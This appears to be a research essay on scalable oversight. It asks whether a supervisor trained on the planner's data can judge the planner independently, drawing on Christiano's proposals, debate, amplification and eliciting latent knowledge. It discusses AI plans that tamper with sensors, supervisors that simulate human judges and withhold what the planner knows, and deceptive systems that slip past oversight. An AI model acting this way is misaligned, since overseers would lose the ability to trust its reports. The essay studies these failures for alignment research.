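# Can a supervisor model trained on the same data as a planner judge the planner's proposals independently?

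## The planner, the supervisor and their shared experience

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. It is needed when a task is too large for a person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person cannot take in enough of either to tell whether an AI system is handling it well, and training a system on the results of economic policy would be very slow because growth figures take years to arrive.

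One proposal pairs the planner with a second model, the supervisor. The planner learns to propose plans or actions that earn a high reward, while the supervisor learns to answer people's questions about what a plan would lead to. Both learn from the same data and experiments, and the supervisor may even be a second output of the planner's network. Because it shares the planner's experience, the supervisor might understand plans that no person can follow. But it might also make the same mistakes as the planner, or understand a plan and still leave the important part out of its answers.

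### Reward, gradient descent and a network with two heads

The planner's kind of training is reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, receives observations in return, and collects a number, the reward, for each action. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards:

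$$V_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in it, and $R$ is the reward function. The formula doesn't specify where $R$ comes from. In chess, it comes from the rules. For a plan to heat a building or reorganise a hospital, someone has to judge the plan, and the supervisor is meant to help that person.

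In current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers choose a loss, a number that is low when the network's outputs are good. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times. It keeps whatever internal mechanisms help lower the loss but doesn't label them, so the people who trained the network may not know what it has learned.

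AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a well-documented example of one network doing two jobs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a "torso" of twenty layers that turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers, and two "heads" that read those numbers. The policy head gives a probability for every possible next move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Both heads can therefore use anything the torso computes about a position. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that both predictions move closer to what happened in games the program played against itself.

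However, available information need not appear in either output. McGrath and colleagues fitted simple linear formulas to the torso's numbers and recovered many of the human chess concepts they looked for, which ranged from pinned pieces to king safety. Neither head has an output for king safety. They also warn that this method finds correlations and cannot establish that the network uses a concept when it picks a move. So saying that a network "knows" something can mean that the information is present in its internals or, more strongly, that its choices depend on that information. The stronger sense matters more for a planner, because what it knows in that sense can affect its plans.

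### Christiano's design of 2018

The proposal has a forerunner in a design that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described in March 2018. It has three parts, which developers train in parallel:

- A policy, together with a value function, learns roughly as AlphaZero does. A search looks ahead through many possible sequences of actions, and the policy learns to predict the move that the search prefers.
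- A predictor learns what the system will observe next, given its past actions. It is a world model, and the search uses it to imagine the results of actions nobody has taken.
- A reward model learns to predict human scores. People look at sequences of actions and predicted observations, chosen because the system rates them as promising, and say how good they are.

Christiano offered this as a benchmark, an example of the powerful, unsafe systems with which a safe system would have to compete, and did not recommend building it. He thought it unsafe partly because the people scoring a plan would end up judging it by its predicted observations, which show only a narrow view of the world. A strong search over actions will favor actions that make those observations attractive, and it is often easier to control what reaches a sensor than to improve the world in front of it. A person who understood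 every action in the plan could notice this manipulation, but Christiano expected plans to become too complicated for that.

All three parts learn from the same experience, and the predictor or the policy may well contain the knowledge that a plan tampers with a sensor. However, no part of the system is designed to report this to the human.

### The set-up of December 2022

Christiano described such a part in a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour in December 2022. By then Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and Alfour was at Conjecture, an AI company. The exchange was one of a series between Conjecture and other groups in the field, which the company reviewed in its *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*. Christiano deliberately described the simplest possible version and said his favourite plan would be more complicated.

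In this version the supervisor is a head on the planner's network. The planner's reward is a person's evaluation of the consequences its plans would have, made with the supervisor's help. The supervisor's reward is an assisted human evaluation of the accuracy of its answers, and both rewards are single numbers. To evaluate an answer, a person asks the supervisor further questions about how good it is and compares it with alternatives.

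Alfour asked what happens when the planner uses a tool, such as a calculator. When the planner proposes using one, the human asks the supervisor what would happen and bases the planner's reward on the answer, so a step that looks dangerous earns a low reward. Christiano usually had in mind a version in which the human sets the reward before anyone sees the result, though he thought basing rewards on results would make little difference to the discussion. If the planner goes ahead, both models see the calculator's output and can revise their predictions, so the planner chooses which experiments to run but doesn't see any results that the supervisor can't.

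Christiano also insisted that gradient descent should shape the network's internals for both jobs at once. Much current work on models that check their own output doesn't do this. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) describes a checker that reads the internals of an already trained text generator through a small head and an adapter, which together add about 1% to the generator's parameters. The generator's own weights stay frozen, so gradient descent never shapes them for checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) comes closer, since it trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. But its training labels come from comparing the model's answers with reference solutions, which don't exist for a plan that nobody has carried out.

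This absence means that much depends on the human, who relies on the supervisor both when grading the planner and when grading the supervisor itself. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), by contrast, one set of parameters both writes and scores answers, with no outside judge. Training can then raise the measured reward by improving the answers or by making the scoring more lenient, and in the worst case the scorer ends up approving everything. Christiano's set-up has some protection against this because a person decides both rewards, but that protection is limited by the person's ability to tell an accurate answer from a plausible one.

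Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, which are the beliefs its plans depend on, whether or not they appear in its output. He did not expect the planner or the supervisor to foresee consequences perfectly. Alfour doubted that evaluations would stay reliable as planners gained new abilities.

### What "independent" can mean

Whether such a supervisor judges plans independently depends on which of three ordinary meanings of the word one has in mind.

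People often call a judge independent if the judge gains nothing from the verdict. An auditor whose pay rises with the client's share price is not independent in this sense. The supervisor formally is, because its reward depends on the accuracy of its answers and not on whether the planner's proposal is accepted. This is independence of training goal, and the two models can have it even if they share every weight outside their output heads.

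A judge may also be independent in that it doesn't have to take the other party's word for things. Christiano calls the demanding version of this informed oversight, in which the judge knows everything relevant that the judged system knows about its own proposal. Equal access to the data helps but isn't enough. A supervisor could receive every observation the planner receives and still miss a pattern that the planner has learned to use, just as two people can watch the same network traffic and only one of them may recognise an attack in it. Joint training of the internals is meant to prevent this.

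Statisticians use "independent" in yet another sense, calling two judges independent if knowing one's errors does not help predict the other's. Suppose the planner and supervisor each misjudge one plan in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about one plan in a hundred. If they always err on the same plans, both are wrong about one in ten, and the supervisor catches none of the planner's mistakes. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so accuracy alone cannot show how useful the supervisor is as a check. That depends on the error correlation, which is how much more often the two models fail on the same cases than their separate error rates would produce by chance.

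Training the supervisor on the same data as the planner helps with informed oversight but probably makes their errors more correlated. A developer could train the supervisor on different data in the hope that it would make different errors, but the supervisor might then lack facts the planner has. I see no reason to expect one choice of training data to be best on both counts.

### One machine, two failures

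In the exchange, Christiano illustrated the supervisor's job with a question about how turning on a machine will affect the temperature in a room. One possible answer was a 30% chance that the temperature falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. I'll add some invented detail to this example to show two different ways a supervisor can fail.

Suppose the managers of a building want a cold room at 20 degrees and follow its temperature on a wall sensor. A machine just below the sensor blows warm air over it, while the rest of the room stays cold. The shared data contain enough to work this out, since frost stays on the windows on days when the sensor reads 20. The planner's network has learned this pattern and uses it in its plans. It proposes the machine when the managers want a better reading, but a different heater when they want fresh plaster to dry, which takes warm air. Yet when the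 managers ask the supervisor what the machine will do to the room, it answers that the temperature will rise to 20 degrees. This is called withheld knowledge, which means that the planner's network has learned something that the supervisor's answers do not reveal. The term does not imply a motive, since the supervisor may just have learned to predict what a person watching the sensor would conclude. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), following earlier work, calls such a model a "human simulator".

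Suppose instead that the machine is a heat pump. It does warm the room by about five degrees in cold weather, but above a certain outdoor temperature it reverses and cools the room. Every run in the shared data took place between December and February. In July, the planner proposes using the machine to dry plaster. The supervisor and the planner's network both predict a rise of five degrees, but the room gets colder. This is a shared blind spot, an error or gap that both models have, so neither flags it.

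The heat-pump supervisor fully met Christiano's standard, because its answer was as correct as the planner's belief. It had no further information to report, so making it more honest would not have helped, but a summer test run or a copy of the manufacturer's manual in the data would have. More data may not help with the wall sensor, because the network already contains the relevant fact and the difficulty is extracting it.

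The two failures can look the same to managers who check the room itself. In both, the planner proposed the machine, the supervisor forecast a warmer room, and the room did not warm up. Telling them apart takes evidence about the planner, from its other plans or from its internals. Some cases are mixed. For example, the planner's network might detect that July is unlike anything in its training data and hedge its plans, while the supervisor forecasts five degrees of warming with full confidence. Neither model can predict what the machine will do, but the planner's doubt is still knowledge withheld from the managers.

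### Amplification and debate

A person who asks one supervisor one question and has little means of testing the answer would miss both failures. Amplification gives that person more help. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to predict the answers that the human and the copies produce together. At first its replies are random and the human does all the work. Once the model has learned the simple answers, the human can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. The team always stays modestly ahead of the model that imitates it. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that uses a slow search to improve on its quick guesses about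 the next move, then trains those guesses to match the search. For the cold room, the human might ask one copy what the sensor reads when the machine runs and another what happens to the frost on the windows, and notice that the replies do not fit together. In July the useful subquestion would be in which months the machine has run, but in both cases the human or a copy has to think of asking.

Debate gives an opponent the job of finding the awkward question. Under the rules in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical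 matter. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the question, not everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. In the case of the wall sensor, a debater who argues against the machine can win by bringing up the frost, so the game rewards it for disclosing what a lone supervisor might leave out. The heat pump is a harder case because its summer conditions differ from those in training. A shorter account of the proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), cautions that debate is a way to get a training signal and does not attempt to deal with such differences, which are known as distributional shift.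 If two debaters have seen only winter runs, one of them may score a point in July by observing that nobody has ever run the machine in summer, but neither can tell the judge that it will cool the room.

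## Arguments that the supervisor learns what the planner learns

Amplification and debate both need a model that understands plans about as well as the planner does. Christiano and Alfour spent much of their December 2022 exchange on whether training would produce such a model.

Christiano argued that supervision might work if people, with assistance, can evaluate a random sample of the planner's decisions well enough. Any action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection would then predictably earn a low reward, so gradient descent would favour a planner that tries to produce good actions. He thought this could fail mainly because either the evaluations might be too poor or training might produce a planner that behaves well only until it gets a chance to pursue some other aim. The supervisor is meant to prevent the first failure.

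Alfour doubted that anyone could know whether the supervisor's evaluations hold for plans too consequential to try out safely. People can check a forecast about tomorrow by waiting a day, but they have no similarly safe way to check these plans, the most important of which may lie outside anything in training.

### A planner that learns to look further ahead

In Alfour's thought experiment, the supervisor and the people it assists can reliably evaluate plans up to one day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day, or even within a week. Then it gains the ability to plan years ahead. The people and the supervisor approve a plan it recommends, and the plan causes harm far in the future.

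Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain how the planner gains its new capability. The planner has no more experience than the supervisor of carrying out plans that last for years, so it must have acquired the ability in some other way. Christiano offered to explain why the supervisor could acquire it too, whichever way Alfour named.

He listed several candidates himself. The planner might use deductive reasoning. It might learn a procedure that works for some number of steps and keeps working when repeated for more. Or it might get better at prediction and use its predictions to search for plans. Each of these is useful for more than planning. A model that can deduce where a plan leads can use the same deduction to answer questions about the plan, and predicting what a plan would lead to is the supervisor's job.

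This argument is a challenge to sceptics to describe something that would help a planner propose long plans but wouldn't help a supervisor understand them. It doesn't prove that no such thing exists. Christiano said he was very interested in specific examples, and Alfour tried to supply one.

### Techniques found by trial

Alfour imagined training the planner by reinforcement learning on more and more complicated real-world tasks. Eventually it would learn enough rules of thumb to develop new ones quickly, without having to store them in its weights. Its environment would then shape these rules more than the training objective did, and he expected the results to be unpredictable. His example was a model that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries nine that fail before finding one that works.

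Christiano answered that the planner has no advantage in this example, because the supervisor learns from the same episodes and so also sees the nine failures and the one success. In his view, gradient descent builds up whatever rules of thumb help a model with its task, and contact with the world matters because it shows which ones help. If understanding the tenth technique helps the planner propose lessons, it should also help the supervisor answer questions about them.

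Alfour and Christiano disagreed partly because they pictured the training differently. Alfour first assumed that developers would train the planner and then fine-tune a supervisor on top of it, perhaps after every pass through the data to keep the gap between the two small. Christiano wanted training to shape the planner's internals for both planning and supervising, so he pictured no such gap.

His answer is less complete for techniques that never enter the weights. Suppose the planner discovers something while in use and keeps it in written notes. The supervisor can see the notes, because both models receive the same data. But gradient descent has not yet trained the supervisor to use them well, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier to understand them as well as the planner does.

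### What the supervisor has to match

Alfour also asked why the supervisor would be well calibrated, meaning that events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Christiano expected gradient descent to correct a supervisor that was systematically over- or underconfident, because that would lower the supervisor's loss. Alfour then suggested that developers stop the training if the planner earns a high reward 95% of the time and the supervisor can't predict when.

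Christiano rejected the test because whether a plan will succeed is a complicated empirical question, and his standard required the supervisor only to match the planner's implicit beliefs.

His reason for thinking that training could achieve this was that gradient descent could teach the supervisor to report the planner's implicit beliefs, and would teach it something else only if that gave a lower loss. This reasoning has two gaps. Gradient descent makes small local changes and may never find the option with the lowest loss. More seriously, the supervisor's loss comes from a person's assisted judgement of accuracy, so the answers with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate. A supervisor that predicted what the person would conclude might score better than one that reported what the planner believed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described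 a closely related problem as central to aligning powerful systems. In that problem, a model that predicts camera footage may internally represent that a plan tampers with the cameras, while the footage looks fine to the people watching.

Christiano told Alfour that his own work focused on withheld knowledge, so he didn't think equal access to experience had solved that problem. The symmetry argument is about whether the supervisor can learn what the planner learns, but a supervisor that can learn a fact may still have no incentive to report it.

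### Tools and successors

Alfour worried that the planner's beliefs would matter less and less. A planner that relies on notes, tools and other programs becomes part of a larger system that does the predicting, acting and learning. A supervisor that matches the beliefs in the planner's network gives little protection if most of the thinking happens outside that network. Alfour compared this to human history. He thought that as people moved from speech to writing and then to telecommunications, they pursued things further and further from what they had pursued before.

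Christiano considered a simple case in which the planner writes a successor that takes over its job. People judge the planner's decisions by their expected consequences, including whether the successor will do what people want, so building a successor is another plan for the supervisor to evaluate. The planner might try to build a safe successor and fail. Christiano compared this to his own relationship with future people who might build AI. He hoped they would do well but knew of no trick to guarantee it.

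Christiano also thought that the objection left the difficulty unexplained. If the planner is hard to align only because it will build a successor that is hard to align, someone still has to say why the successor is hard to align, and repeating the argument for the successor's successor doesn't explain it. Alfour replied that AI systems would change much faster than human culture has. Christiano answered that their ability to deal with the changes would speed up too, so Alfour needed to show that they would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting similarly better at avoiding them. Alfour agreed that he had to show this, and they moved on to other topics.

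Christiano conceded a point that limits the symmetry argument. A model with a workspace, even just pencil and paper, can do kinds of thinking that don't occur inside its network. In principle, such a system could deliberately and creatively disempower everyone without anything inside the network representing that it was doing so. A supervisor could share every belief in the planner's network and still have nothing to report. The relevant information would be spread across the notes and how the planner used them, and someone would have to think to ask about it.

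### Equal observations and unequal understanding

Christiano's earlier work on informed oversight gives more reason for caution, using the example of an AI system that is meant to produce original paintings. A judge may be unable to tell whether a painting is original without knowing which other works inspired it. If the system looks at stored images while it paints, the judge can check which ones it used. But if the system has memorised the images in its weights, the judge needs a new technique to extract that information. Even with a copy of every training image, the judge may not be able to find the one that inspired the painting.

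For ideal reasoners this difficulty doesn't arise. Suppose that the planner and the supervisor start from the same assumptions and immediately draw every conclusion that their information supports. The planner has information $I_P$, and the supervisor's information $I_S$ includes all of it. Let $U(a)$ be how good action $a$ really is, and let the supervisor reward each action with its best estimate, $\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_S]$. The planner can only guess this estimate from what it knows, and by a standard rule of probability its best guess is

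$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_S] \,\big|\, I_P\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid I_P]$$

The right-hand side is the planner's own estimate of how good the action is. The planner therefore has no expected gain from fooling the supervisor, and does best by choosing the action it rates highest.

Real models have limited computing time, so a supervisor may be more capable than the planner overall and still miss an argument that the planner happened to find. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) illustrates this difficulty with small puzzles. In one, the planner has to submit a fragment of a Sudoku grid, and the fragment is good if it belongs to some complete solution. The planner solves the puzzle and submits a fragment of its solution. The supervisor can find solutions too, but most of them don't contain this fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment is good.

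Two more of the puzzles use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One example is SHA256, which turns any message into a string of fixed length. In the first puzzle, the planner should output a string that the function produces from an input beginning with 111. In the second, it should avoid such strings, and the intended strategy is to pick a string at random. In both cases, the supervisor receives a meaningless string and can't score it properly.

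In the first version, the planner can prove its claim by giving the supervisor the input, which is quick to check. In the second, a planner that picked its string at random has no similar proof to offer, and one that cheated has no incentive to reveal it. Checking a plan for concealed flaws is more like the second version, because the supervisor needs evidence that there is no flaw.

Sharing weights would not solve these puzzles by itself. A supervisor with the planner's skills can compute the function but, like the planner, can't invert it. It would have to read the network's activations from when the planner was working out the string. One remedy jessicat considers is to let the supervisor see the planner's thought processes, which requires some understanding of how the planner's mind is organised. Joint training might provide that understanding without anyone having to describe the organisation,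 which makes a head on the planner's own network more promising than a separate model trained on the same data.

### Wei Dai's questions

In an earlier online discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked Christiano for an example where informed oversight mattered more than it does for art. Christiano described a person who wants an AI system to protect them from attack and gives it a high reward whenever no attack appears to have occurred. The system searches for actions that will lead the person to conclude that no attack has occurred, and one way to achieve this is to undermine whatever would have alerted them.

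Dai suggested giving a low score to any action whose rationale the judge couldn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a planner that avoided them all would fall behind less cautious competitors. Amplification might eventually make the judge strong enough to understand such an action, but by then a stronger planner would have found more sophisticated ones. Dai also proposed that the planner explain its reasons. Christiano objected that the judge sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which leads towards debate. He added that a planner can know things because of complicated regularities in its training data that a hint from the planner wouldn't convey.

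Dai then guessed that the planner's advantage came from having absorbed information from all its past training, while the judge approaches each new case from a fixed state of knowledge. He suggested that perhaps the judge should have the training data as well. Christiano agreed that access to the data was a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but he saw no guarantee that the judge could use it as effectively as the planner had. Gradient descent had tuned the planner's parameters on the data, and Christiano found it "very non-obvious" how the judge's explicit reasoning could capture everything the planner had learned.

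The 2022 set-up partly answers this worry. Gradient descent tunes the supervisor's parameters on the same data as the planner's, so the supervisor can pick up regularities that nobody could put into an argument. This is the strongest argument for the symmetry claim, and it makes the supervisor a better-informed judge than the one Dai had in mind. However, the person who decides the rewards still relies on explicit reasoning. If the supervisor has learned a regularity it can't explain, that person must either trust its answer or give it a lower reward.

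In another exchange, Christiano said that a judge, such as the supervisor, needs to understand what facts a model knows, which is a narrower task than reverse-engineering the model completely. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the formula by hand, but the regression probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't.

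### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define exactly what such a judge would need to know. He called a question-answering system ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation below a certain complexity. Here the system is the supervisor and the computation is the planner.

The first step is to decide what the supervisor and the planner each believe. This is simple for the supervisor, because people ask it questions and take its answers as its beliefs. The planner may answer no questions, or answer them dishonestly, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. An observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. An observer could also ask how a program's behaviour depends on facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327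 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, it in some sense knows that the number is prime. An attribution is unreasonable if the observer, rather than the program, does the hard work of finding the answer. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will say yes to Fermat's Last Theorem, but that doesn't suggest it has the proof.

The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better than another. It would be too strict to require the supervisor to be more accurate about every quantity, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. A football fan who learns that the team's best player is injured will sensibly expect a defeat, even on a day when the team goes on to win. Christiano's definition instead relies on the judgement of an observer, whose expectations are $\mathbb{E}$. Write $\mathbb{E}^S$ for the supervisor's expectations and $\mathbb{E}^P$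 for some set of expectations attributed to the planner. The supervisor dominates the planner if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^S, \mathbb{E}^P)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^S[X] \,\big|\, \Phi(\mathbb{E}^S, \mathbb{E}^P)\,\big]$$

The supervisor dominates the planner if the observer adopts the supervisor's beliefs, whatever the observer learns about what the two models believe. If the supervisor expects a room to be at 5 degrees and the planner expects 20, the observer should expect about 5. A family of supervisors is ascription universal if, for every computation, the member matched to that computation dominates it.

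A short argument then shows why such a supervisor could safely rank a planner's actions. Let the reward for each action be the supervisor's estimate of how good it is, $\mathbb{E}^S[U(a)]$, and suppose that the planner chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ has the higher reward. Take $X$ to be the difference $U(a_1) - U(a_2)$, and let $\Phi$ be the fact that the supervisor expects this difference to be positive. The definition gives

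$$\mathbb{E}[U(a_1) - U(a_2) \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^S[U(a_1) - U(a_2)] \,\big|\, \Phi\,\big] > 0$$

so the observer also expects $a_1$ to be better. Adding facts about the planner's beliefs to $\Phi$ leaves the conclusion unchanged. If the planner knew that $a_1$ would only blow warm air over a wall sensor, the supervisor would already have taken this into account in its estimate. The argument assumes that the planner really does choose the action with the higher reward, and it sets aside what happens when the planner meets situations unlike those in training.

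The inequality is easy to derive because the definition includes nearly everything one would want from a supervisor, but building a supervisor that satisfies the definition is hard. Christiano asked first whether a scheme such as debate would be universal if the debaters played perfectly, and second whether sharing weights with the planner, or having tools to read its internals, would be enough to get close to perfect play in practice. One of his practical candidates was a debate whose debaters train jointly with the planner, which resembles the 2022 set-up. He thought none of his candidates was plausibly universal without an additional mechanism.

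Christiano also considered how hard it would be for a supervisor to match different kinds of planner. A planner that works by deduction is relatively easy, since the supervisor can follow the steps and check the axioms against the data. Another planner might simulate a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but only as the positions of atoms. The supervisor has to find a translation from atoms to people, and Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the simulation. His strangest case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule and reading the forecast off one corner. The program works, but there may be no understandable argument for why. The supervisor would have to learn from the program's record of success what the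 other numbers stand for and whether to trust them. Christiano called his reasoning about this case speculative, and such opaque methods worried him most.

He was more hopeful about a process that designs another process, which is close to the case of a successor that came up with Alfour. A supervisor that understands the designer's beliefs also understands why the designer expects its creation to work, so it starts on the new process with more knowledge than it had before. This applies only where a designer has beliefs about the result, so it doesn't help with a larger system that grows up around the planner without being designed.

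### A planner with habits instead of beliefs

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out a way for a dangerous system to pass such a test. He treated ascription universality as a formal version of honesty, in which an honest system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any beliefs attributed to it in another way. Christiano said this differed from his own definition but thought it was probably a better approach in the long run.

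Hubinger asked readers to imagine a system that is deceiving its programmers, and then to replace it with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table produces the same deceptive behaviour without any internal reasoning, so someone who examines it for hidden beliefs will find none and may wrongly conclude that it is safe. The same problem can arise in real AI systems, because training can install a harmful response without any reasoning behind it, for example when a model learns to imitate a more powerful system. Hubinger thought that counting the beliefs of whatever systems helped to create the model could repair the definition. A practical guarantee would be much harder, since it might require making the training process as transparent as the finished network.

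The same difficulty affects Christiano's standard for the supervisor. A simpler planner for the cold room might propose the machine below the sensor whenever the managers complain, because this proposal earned high rewards in training. It would have no belief about what the machine does to the sensor. The supervisor could match all of this planner's implicit beliefs and still never mention that the rest of the room stays cold. The frost on the windows is in the data, but both models might have drawn no conclusion from it. Dai raised a related worry that training might favour a planner whose reasoning unintentionally triggers a flaw in the judge. Training would then select plans that the supervisor overrates, even though neither model would have any knowledge to withhold.

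### Errors that both models make

The symmetry argument compares the supervisor only with the planner, so if the planner's belief is false, the argument gives no reason to expect a truer one from the supervisor. Christiano acknowledged this. He told Alfour that he was worried about an AI system using whatever abilities it had to deliberately disempower humanity, not about whether a system was well calibrated about plans that might end the world. The standard makes sense for that danger because a planner can't deliberately cause a consequence it doesn't foresee, but the standard offers much less protection against accidents.

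Christiano's mechanisms for planning further ahead can also spread one model's error to the other. In the heat pump example, two models that share a false premise about July will deduce the same false conclusions from it. If the planner forecasts a whole summer by repeating a one-day forecast, the error enters at every step, and a supervisor that has learned the procedure will make the same error. Trials can correct a shared error only after the models have made it.

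In Alfour's example of the teaching techniques, neither model knew before the trials which technique would work. If people set rewards before seeing results, as Christiano usually imagined, the supervisor would have had to help judge all nine failures in advance. Failed lessons would waste a few afternoons, but Alfour had originally asked about plans too dangerous to execute just to see what happens, and the first failure of such a plan might be irreversible.

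## Why a supervisor may not report what the planner knows

No supervisor can report a fact that neither model has learned, so suppose the planner has learned the relevant fact. If Christiano is right that the supervisor can learn whatever the planner learns, gradient descent could produce a truthful supervisor, but other supervisors may also have a low loss. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, describes one that gives the same answers as a truthful supervisor throughout training and gives wrong answers only afterwards, on plans that people can't check. Researchers now use the report's title for the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

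### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, which an AI system operates in combinations that are often too complicated for the owners to follow. As in Christiano's 2018 design, a world model predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted footage people would score highest. This setup has the same weakness as the 2018 design, since a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens can score as well as a plan that stops a thief.

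Christiano and colleagues add a supervisor by attaching a second head to the world model. The head shares the computation the world model uses to infer what is happening, and it answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. In Christiano's 2022 version, the supervisor is attached to the planner's own network instead. However, Christiano and colleagues say that the problem applies almost unchanged to a planner that learns by reinforcement learning without a separate world model.

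"Knowing" has a fairly clear meaning in this example. Suppose a thief hangs a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the screen tears an hour later. A world model that predicts an empty pedestal behind the tear must have some internal feature that tracks where the diamond is, and this feature lowers its loss. Christiano and colleagues focus on clear cases like this one and set aside borderline ones.

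### Two supervisors with the same score

People can't label plans they don't understand, so the developers have to train the supervisor on easier ones. They might use a weak AI system to operate the vault, so that any attempt to tamper with the camera is crude enough for anyone to notice. They hope that a supervisor that learns to answer correctly in these cases will still do so when a stronger planner takes over.

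A direct translator would report what the planner knows. It reads what the world model represents about the diamond and puts this into human terms. A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted footage, and answers as a person who saw them would. The supervisor in the cold room may have been a human simulator. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens under the plan | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
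|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames of video | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

Both supervisors match every label, so they have the same loss, and the labels don't push gradient descent towards either one. Adding the fourth case to the training data would make things worse if a fooled person labelled it, because the human simulator would reproduce the wrong label and training would penalize the direct translator for its correct answer.

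Christiano and colleagues thought that developers could probably keep such labelling mistakes rare enough. Developers could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and train an AI critic to point out reasons for doubt. If 10,000 labelled cases were enough to teach the supervisor to translate, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do little harm. Christiano and colleagues focused mostly on perfect labels because the problem remains even then.

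*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about two cases in which an evaluator rewards answers that agree with its own best guess. The paper calls an answer honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable, even if that value is false. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn to predict them, then every model that performs optimally simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, honesty and simulation earn the same reward in every training situation, so a method that has no preference among equally capable models may produce either. The paper's example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels and later meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

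Neither theorem establishes how often this will happen. The theorem about mistakes concerns optimal models, and a real network may never learn the pattern in a few rare errors. The theorem about perfect feedback rules out certainty only for methods that depend solely on the model's behaviour. Methods that examine the network's internals might still provide it, and gradient descent might happen to favour honest models.

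The joint training that Christiano wanted in 2022 doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will report what the planner knows either. A planner rewarded according to human judgements will probably learn a lot about how people judge, and a supervisor on the same network could reuse this knowledge to simulate them. The 2021 report describes such reuse as almost inevitable when the two parts train together. The report's main counterexamples don't depend on this reuse, since a supervisor could also learn to simulate people from scratch. Still, sharing a network makes it easier for the supervisor to predict what people will believe, as well as giving it access to the facts.

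### Penalties that might favour the truth

If the labels can't separate the two supervisors, developers might add a penalty that depends on how a supervisor computes its answers. Training then looks for the supervisor $S$ that minimises

$$L(S) + \lambda R(S)$$

where $L$ is the loss on labelled questions, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. When $L$ is equal, $R$ decides. Christiano and colleagues searched for a penalty that always favours the direct translator. They treated the search as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where it produces a human simulator. One such world is enough to reject the strategy.

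The builder might start by penalising complexity, which could favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The translator only needs to know how the world model represents each human concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. But the translator may have to grow with the world model, while the simulator's size depends only on people, so the penalty could favour the simulator if the world model is large enough.

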